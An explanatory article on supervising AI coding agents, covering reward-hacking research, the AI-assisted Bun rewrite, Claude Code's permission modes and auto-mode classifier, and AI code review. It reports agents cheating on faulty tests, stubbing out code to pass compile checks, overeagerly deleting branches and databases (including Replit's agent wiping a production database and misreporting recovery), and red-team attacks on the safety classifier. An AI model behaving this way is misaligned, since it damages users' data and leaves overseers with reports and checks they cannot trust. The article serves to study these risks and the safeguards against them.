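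Claude Code saves a *checkpoint* of the files before it edits them, and the user can go back to an earlier one, restoring the code, the conversation or both. If three attempted repairs have each made the login page worse, the volunteer can return to the point before the first instead of asking for a fourth. However, checkpoints don't track changes made by commands that the agent ran, such as deleting records from the member database, and restoring one can't recall a sent email. Users also have to be able to find the feature, and the diagram maker, who wanted to undo some changes, struggled to locate the equivalent in Cursor.

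A fresh session removes the failed attempts from the model's context, but it also removes everything useful except standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md. The first prompt therefore has to include what the last session established. The volunteer might attach her plan and write that the links work, the email never arrives, and two attempts to change the email template made no difference.

She can also have Claude Code start a second agent with its own context window, give it the plan and the diff, and ask it to look for faults. The second agent hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, so it is less likely to accept the same wrong assumption. But it may well be the same model, in which case it can miss the same faults.

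### Why passing the tests is weaker than being correct

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, which is one reason that code can work and still be insecure. The volunteer's plan asks for three tests. It doesn't cover whether a member's first link should stop working when they request a second, or whether a new password should log out somebody who has already broken into the account. The tests pass whichever way the agent handled these cases.

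The agent may also write a test that matches its own mistake. Suppose the volunteer meant that each link could change a password once, but the agent takes "works only once" to mean that the page behind the link opens only once. It builds that and writes a test to check that the page won't open a second time, and the test passes. But some email services automatically open links to scan them for malware. Members who use such a service can never reset their passwords, because the scan uses up each link before they click it. Running the test again won't expose the misunderstanding, but a person who reads the test might notice it.

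An agent can satisfy a check without doing the task. It might write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, or edit the test. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often coding agents cheated on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

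Those two rates come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Honest code could not pass in these experiments, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat when the tests are sound.

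In another result, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that statement, and with no teammates' work to copy, 4 of 68 did. "Keep going until the tests pass" is a natural thing to type into Claude Code, and it puts similar weight on passing the tests. It seems wise to add that reporting a bad test is acceptable, and to look closely at any changes to the tests in the diff.

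### Bun: a million lines that nobody could review one by one

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate about 535,000 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in Bun's memory handling had caused years of crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of those mistakes.

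The finished change added just over a million lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he came to trust it. He has a stake in how the work is judged, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its pre-release models for much of the job. However, the code is public, and outsiders have examined it.

Sumner's main standard of correctness was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does when it runs, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the change only after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the team tests. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really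 running.

He started by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

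The agents used compiler errors and failing tests as their lists of things to fix. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Later, 972 test files failed in the first CI run, and two days after that 23 were failing.

The agents also satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and Claude stopped doing both within a few hours. When something went wrong, Sumner typically changed the process that produced the code and seldom repaired the code himself. He compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, mainly to check that the reviewers were catching real differences.

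### What broke afterwards

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked until the rewrite broke them. The complete test suite had passed without catching them, but the team had since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One bug involved an *assertion*, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. Bun's Zig code performed a necessary step inside an assertion, and Zig runs that step in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for debugging, so the step was missing from the version users received. As a result, a feature that updates a web page as its developer edits the code sometimes failed.

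Another regression came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The test suite evidently had no test with enough files to exceed it.

The 11 days covered the translation but not the work of preparing it for release. The team published the first stable version with the Rust code, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August, about three months after the merge. Meanwhile, critics had become impatient. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Tom Lockwood (2026) counted 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Tero Piirainen, a long-time user, listed several missed release dates in his complaint, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. An open pull request is not necessarily a fault, so Lockwood's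 numbers are better evidence that agents were proposing changes faster than the project was dealing with them.

Many people were already running the new code by then. Sumner reported that Claude Code had used it since 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed. In July, Willison looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026).

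The notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), from 4 September, list at least seven more regressions found after the stable release of version 1.4.0, including downloads that stopped too early. The notes do not attribute these to the translation, and version 1.4.0 contained many other changes. The count of 19 therefore covers only the regressions the team knew about in July, and nobody has published a final figure.

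### Why a port is easier to verify than a new product

Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar rewrite would require a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Bun's rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

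The test suite was so useful because Sumner was making a *port*, a version of an existing program in another language. The old program defines almost everything the new one should do, so if the two give different results for the same input, the new one is probably wrong. The tests were also written before the port, so the agents' misunderstandings of it could not have affected them. A port can also carry over old mistakes, such as a faulty calculation in the Zig code that crashed the new program under Rust's stricter checks.

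A new product has no older version to compare with. The tool library has no reset links yet, so somebody has to decide that they should last 30 minutes, and somebody has to think of trying a link twice. The volunteer has a small version of Sumner's advantage for the parts of the app she isn't changing. The app's login tests existed before the agent started, and some of them should fail if the new feature changes how members log in.

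## Who approves what the agent does while it works?

While the volunteer's agent builds the reset link, it also runs commands, and a command can do harm that no code review will catch. Faulty code usually does no harm until somebody publishes it, so a reviewer has time to find the fault. But if the agent deletes the member records or posts the password for the library's email account on a public website, the damage is immediate.

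These two risks are largely independent. An agent can write a good reset page but wipe the database while doing it, or write an insecure page without running any dangerous commands. A check on the agent's actions has to happen before each command runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, for example by using a password it found. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (*prompt injection*). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice at the time.

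The company keeps a log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database, the live database a service depends on. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

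### What each setting permits

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes along with the work each one suits.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edit project files and run common file commands, such as moving a file | Code that the user reviews as it changes |
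| Plan | Read files and run commands to explore; edits normally wait for an approved plan | Studying code before changing it |
| Auto | Anything that the classifier or a rule doesn't stop | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest | Automated jobs such as CI |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Isolated machines only |

Users can add rules to these modes. An *allow rule* lets matching commands run without a permission prompt, and an *ask rule* forces a prompt. A *deny rule* blocks matching commands in every mode, including bypass mode. The volunteer might allow the command that runs her tests and deny the one that publishes the site.

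The *sandbox* is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether Claude Code asks before running a command. The sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a running command can reach, including which folders it can change. Users can combine the sandbox with manual mode and let sandboxed commands run without prompts. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in, and Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a stricter setting.

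Bypass mode keeps a few safeguards, such as a prompt before the agent deletes the user's whole home folder. Users have to enable the mode when they start Claude Code and accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments without internet access, where the agent can't damage anything outside them.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Claude Code used to start in manual mode and ask before every file edit and command. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

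Enterprise customers, and people who pay through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, kept manual mode as their starting mode a little longer. From version 2.1.283, released by early October, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

A session still starts in manual mode if the user has made that the default, the organisation has turned auto mode off or uses Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, or the model is an older one that doesn't support auto mode. Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present also start in manual mode. Since nobody can answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script or a rule approves it.

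### How auto mode decides

Suppose the volunteer's agent wants to run a command that changes the member database. In auto mode, the decision goes like this:

1. Claude Code checks her rules. A matching deny rule blocks the command, and a matching ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project. A database command is neither, so it goes on to the next step.
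3. The classifier, which is a separate model, reviews the command. It receives the volunteer's messages, most of the agent's actions and the CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow something harmful.
4. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the volunteer.

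By default, the classifier blocks changes to the structure of a production database, so it should stop this command if the database is the live one. It also blocks publishing to production, sending sensitive data to outside services, and merging a pull request that no person has approved. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

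When auto mode launched, its block list included pushing (uploading) changes directly to a project's main branch. The documentation from November 2026 lists pushes to any ordinary branch, including the main one, as allowed by default. A team that wants a person to read every change before it reaches the main branch therefore needs another safeguard, such as an ask rule or branch protection on GitHub.

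Users can also set limits in the chat. If the volunteer types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block any attempt to publish the site until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds that limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear in a long session, like any other early instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

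### Approval fatigue

Anthropic justifies the new default mainly by *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving prompts without reading them.

Usage data from Anthropic fits this account. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands (text commands to the operating system). Many of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad but keeps narrow ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

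A high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve those 97. Similarly, a reviewer may reject a plan out of preference rather than because it contains an error. If a plan set reset links to expire after an hour, the volunteer might send it back because she prefers 30 minutes, even though an hour isn't a mistake. Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires showing them dangerous commands.

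### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

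The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved and allowed six they blocked. The remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

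| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone caught 89.0%, and the tester alone caught 13.6%.

The testers also did worse than usual on the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They stopped six of these 116 commands, but at their usual rate of 13.6% they would have stopped about 16. These commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

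These combined figures hold only if people would behave the same way with both checks in place, and they might not. Auto mode shows far fewer prompts, so people may read each one more carefully, but they may also read less carefully if they know a classifier is checking too. The closest evidence on how people do when they have seen few prompts is the 17% catch rate early in a session, which is still low.

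### How far to trust the result

Anthropic makes the product, chose the dangerous commands and ran the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they lacked the knowledge and motive of a developer who sees the name of their company's live database in a command. This makes the study a poor estimate of how often a careful developer would catch a dangerous command when working on their own code.

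Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but another cause may be that the testers who got through 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start.

A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic measured false alarms separately in the spring and found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions.

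Even with these discounts, careful owners would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Some may manage that when they approve only a few important actions, but most people seem unlikely to do so at the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that the feature is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious harm.

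### Evidence from real sessions and harder tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

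Unlike the study of testers, this comparison covers real work, but users chose their own modes. If they kept manual mode for riskier jobs, more manual sessions would go wrong however good the prompts were. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use. The gap supports the study's result but doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

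Auto mode's miss rate varies widely with the test. In the spring, Anthropic tried it on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

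The classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, a rate of false alarms that would probably send many users back to bypass mode. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The designers accepted the additional misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

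Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, design attacks on auto mode, and used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result reflects the models' own resistance more than the protection auto mode adds, because even in bypass mode the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

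In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and don't consider the results contradictory. Their tasks made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go in pursuing it. Most coding requests are probably less ambiguous, and the classifier has changed since April, so 81% is not an estimate of today's miss rate in ordinary work. The result does show that a high catch rate on clearly dangerous commands may not carry over to ambiguous requests.

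Users can reduce this ambiguity by giving specific instructions. "Delete the test accounts I created today in the practice database" gives the agent and the classifier more information than "tidy up the accounts".

### Do experienced users monitor the agent or just get used to it?

People were giving Claude Code more freedom well before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

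More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the combination as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the same numbers could arise even if users paid no more attention. In manual mode, a user can stop a bad command by answering no, but without prompts the user has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if people were watching less closely. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people finding the setting they preferred.

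People seem to have interrupted Claude more to manage the work than to guard against danger, though a correction can do both. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The testers' results suggest that users commonly grow used to individual commands, but experienced users may well still be monitoring the direction of the work. Researchers could learn more by placing a harmless but alarming action in sessions without approval prompts and recording how often new and experienced users stop it in time. A user who notices the agent building the wrong page can stop it after a minute with little lost, but the agent may delete a database in less than a second.

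### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was vibe coding an application on Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told Replit's agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

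The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model. A permission prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse the command, provided he read it. Today's auto mode is designed to block commands that violate a freeze like his and would probably have stopped this one, but it sometimes misses commands it should block. A separate development database, with no way for the agent to reach the live one, would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

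Limits on access also reduce the number of approvals, which makes the remaining ones easier to take seriously. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode for most work but block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole folders. One engineer goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews pull requests on his behalf, because that work affects other teams.

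The volunteer can do something similar for the reset link. She gives the agent a practice database with invented members and keeps the password for the real one on the hosting company's site, where the agent has no login. She adds a deny rule for the command that publishes the app and leaves auto mode on for everything else. The feature needs one new table in the live database to record which links members have used. She makes a backup, reads the command that creates the table and runs it herself.

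## Who reviews the finished code, and what does review catch?

The agent has finished the reset link, the tests pass, and the pull request is open. The volunteer could merge it now or ask someone to read the diff first.

Code reviewers find faults before they reach users, and they also learn how the program now works, which spreads understanding through the team. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) mentions both benefits but deals mainly with finding faults.

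Reviewers also tell the author about parts of the program that the diff doesn't show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. About 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many such references. In one case, an agent had written documentation about a function, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag also cites earlier research that found more defects after release in modules whose reviewers lacked expertise.

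Vibe coding skips review, so faults that don't show up in use stay in the code, and nobody learns how it works. That lack of understanding hardly matters for a weekend project with one owner, but when several volunteers maintain an app, whoever takes over next inherits code that no person has ever understood.

### Why review became the bottleneck

Code review used to keep up with code writing without anyone planning for it. Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Even so, the median wait for a first review across internal projects at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was often measured in hours (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026).

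Because agents write code much faster than people do, reviewers have more to read, but they read no faster than before. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year. Customers told Anthropic that reviewers skimmed many of their pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

In the largest study of the problem, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used activity records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026 to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Woodruff (2026) reports their main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

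| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to its approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks in the firm's tracking system | +13.7% |

The firms wrote far more code but finished only slightly more work, and even that increase was borderline. Much of the extra code was waiting for review or going back for changes.

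Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding at these firms fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. These figures don't suggest that reviewers were approving code without scrutiny. Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams end up rubber-stamping agents' code, and he withdrew the claim. He still cautions that firms that pay for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that the data include no outages.

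Hiring more reviewers wouldn't quickly solve the problem. In 82.8% of the reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. The team measures how many people approve each change, how many comments they write, and how long changes wait for them.

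By October 2026, a typical change went through these steps:

1. **Before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. **CI.** Automatic checks build and package the program and test it on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. **AI code review.** Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents check each reported bug and vote on whether it is real, and the ones that survive appear on the pull request in order of severity.
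4. **Security review.** Claude makes a separate pass for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Human approval.** A classifier judges how risky the change is and requires approval from nobody, one person or two.
6. **Merge queue.** The checks run again on the latest shared code with the change applied. This can catch two changes that work separately but fail together.
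7. **Staged release.** The change starts behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new version of the program. Anthropic's employees use it first. It then goes to users who receive the latest version, and later to those on the stable version, which trails behind.
8. **Rollback.** The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, fix the code or revert the change.

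An agent's approval never counts as a person's, and some files always need human review, however safe the classifier rates the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's response to the team's post, lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files. The likely reasons are that a broken updater could prevent users from receiving the fix for it, and that an agent that could edit the CI files unsupervised could weaken the checks on its own work.

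The web hosting company Vercel has a similar arrangement. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a classifier, built on Google's Gemini model, that labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure always go to a person, so the volunteer's reset link would too. The low-risk list includes documentation, styling and tests. Approving tests automatically seems odd, because an agent that weakens a test makes it easier for later mistakes to get through.

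The Claude Code team also had to limit how many times its agents review a change. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. A fix can introduce a new bug for the reviewer to report, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the approach.

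The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer. If a faulty update once deleted users' settings, for example, the team gives the reviewer that update and checks whether it reports the bug. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on these cases. The score measures how well the reviewer catches faults that really happened, but it can't show how well it catches kinds of fault the team has never noticed.

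### Merges doubled, and the reverted share fell

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

The number of reverted changes can rise even when the share falls. Suppose the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it had merged exactly twice as many in September and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, to 3%, it would have reverted 60 changes, a fifth more than in June. Both published figures are given as "more than", so the actual number of reverts could have gone up or down.

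Reverts also undercount faults, because they leave out bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that the team handled by switching off a flag or merging a fix. If engineers started using flags more often, reverts would fall even if the code were no better. The models improved over those months too, and agents may have split their work into smaller, safer changes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the review process.

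The reverted share went down. It probably would have gone up if having people read less of the code had made the code much worse.

### What AI reviewers catch and what developers use

Anthropic sells a product called Code Review, modelled on its own internal reviewer. Several agents examine each pull request, and larger or more complex ones get more agents. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using it internally. The company describes it as more thorough and more expensive than its older, open source GitHub reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), teams can now choose a quick, standard or deep review for each project.

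Developers can also type `/code-review` to run a review before anyone else sees the code. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that at low effort the command reports only high-confidence findings. At higher effort it also reports less certain ones, so the developer catches more bugs but has to check more false alarms.

The rise from 16% to 54% shows that more changes received comments, but a comment is useful only if it is right and somebody acts on it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) measured how often people act on review comments. They collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a particular block of changed code, from 300 open source projects on GitHub. The conversations dated from 2022 to November 2025. They identified 16 AI reviewers, including Claude Code, and used a language model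 to sort the comments by type. One researcher checked a sample of 383 by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers commented on a wider range of things. When they reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. Another 4–6% of their comments passed on knowledge about the project or its conventions. Both kinds of comment help people understand the code and the project, which is the second purpose of review, and the AI reviewers wrote very few of them.

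Zhong and colleagues also looked at suggestions that included replacement code. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line to something closer to it, kept the change, and merged the pull request. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
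| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |

Developers therefore adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, despite the much lower adoption rate, but they read, skipped or rejected some 73,000 other AI suggestions. Developers also adopted 53.7% of people's suggestions for fixing defects, compared with 16.7% of AI reviewers'. But the AI reviewers made more than 50 times as many of these suggestions, so developers adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and about 330 from people. Comparing those totals is unfair to people because they often describe a bug in words and leave the author to fix it, and those comments don't count as suggestions here.

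Whether an author adopts a suggestion doesn't show whether it was correct, because an author might ignore a correct suggestion that is trivial or accept a poor one that looks harmless. Accepted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than accepted human suggestions.

In a smaller sample, Claude Code did less well than AI reviewers overall on two measures. About 20% of its comments concerned defects, compared with 40%, and 22.5% of the conversations it started led to a code change, compared with 31.2%. These data predate December 2025, so they describe older models.

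The study provides little evidence about the Claude Code team's situation, in which AI reviews code that AI wrote. Only 928 of the conversations were of that kind, and in 872 of those an agent was reviewing its own code.

### When the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

Claude writes most of the Claude Code team's code, and all the AI reviewers in the team's process are also Claude. paddo's main objection is that votes from copies of one model aren't independent, because five copies of Claude share the same blind spots.

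Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 faults in the code, and each of two reviewers catches 80% of them. The first reviewer misses 20. What gets past both depends on how the second reviewer does on those 20:

- If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 80% of the remaining 20, and 4 faults get through.
- If the second reviewer misses half of the 20, then 10 get through.
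- If they share every blind spot, the second reviewer misses all 20. Adding it has achieved nothing.

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, five independent reviewers would together miss about 3 in 10,000 (0.2⁵), while five that share every blind spot would still miss 20 in 100. Real reviewers fall between the two. Copies of the same model vary from run to run, and a fresh context removes some shared mistakes, so they are unlikely to share every blind spot.

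Voting can remove false alarms but can't catch a bug that every agent overlooked, because the voters in the team's process only judge bugs that another agent has already reported.

paddo offers two kinds of evidence that models repeat their own mistakes. The first comes from replaying real changes from a working codebase and grading each model's attempt with the tests for the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four different effort levels, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, no model from any company passed. These tests concern writing code and not reviewing it, but a model that keeps making a mistake may well fail to see it in somebody else's diff.

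The second is a log of reviews from 20 September to 27 October 2026. After Claude reviews a change, paddo has a model from another company review the same diff, and Claude then checks the findings against the code. In 51 logged cases, a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and it found at least one serious bug in 29 of them. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded those.

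The figure of 29 out of 51 is "a signal, not a benchmark," according to paddo, who gives several reasons. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Some authors had added code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. The 51 reviews also covered far fewer than 51 separate changes, since the serious bugs came from about ten.

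The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude. A second look at a large change tends to find something, so part of the effect may come from looking twice rather than from using a different model. Someone could test this by giving the same diffs to a second Claude reviewer and to another company's model, then comparing how many of the bugs missed by the first review each one finds, and which ones. Adding a different model, as paddo advises, seems sensible because it takes one extra command, but nobody knows yet how much it helps.

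### Is code that nobody has read still supervised?

The Claude Code team can merge code that no person has read if the classifier marks the change as not needing a human approver. The process still fits the definition of a supervised agent workflow because tests, reviewers and the merge queue can each stop the change. But OpenSSF exempts code from the label "vibe coded" only when a human has reviewed it, so the same change could count as vibe coding under its definition.

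In its defence, Anthropic argues that whether a person has read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong. A tired engineer can approve 2,000 lines after only scrolling through them. For a one-line change to a button's colour, a screenshot may be more informative than a careful reading of the code. Wang and two co-authors would rather ask what could go wrong with a particular change and which check, automated or human, is best able to catch it. paddo fully agrees with this approach but objects to the choice of reviewers.

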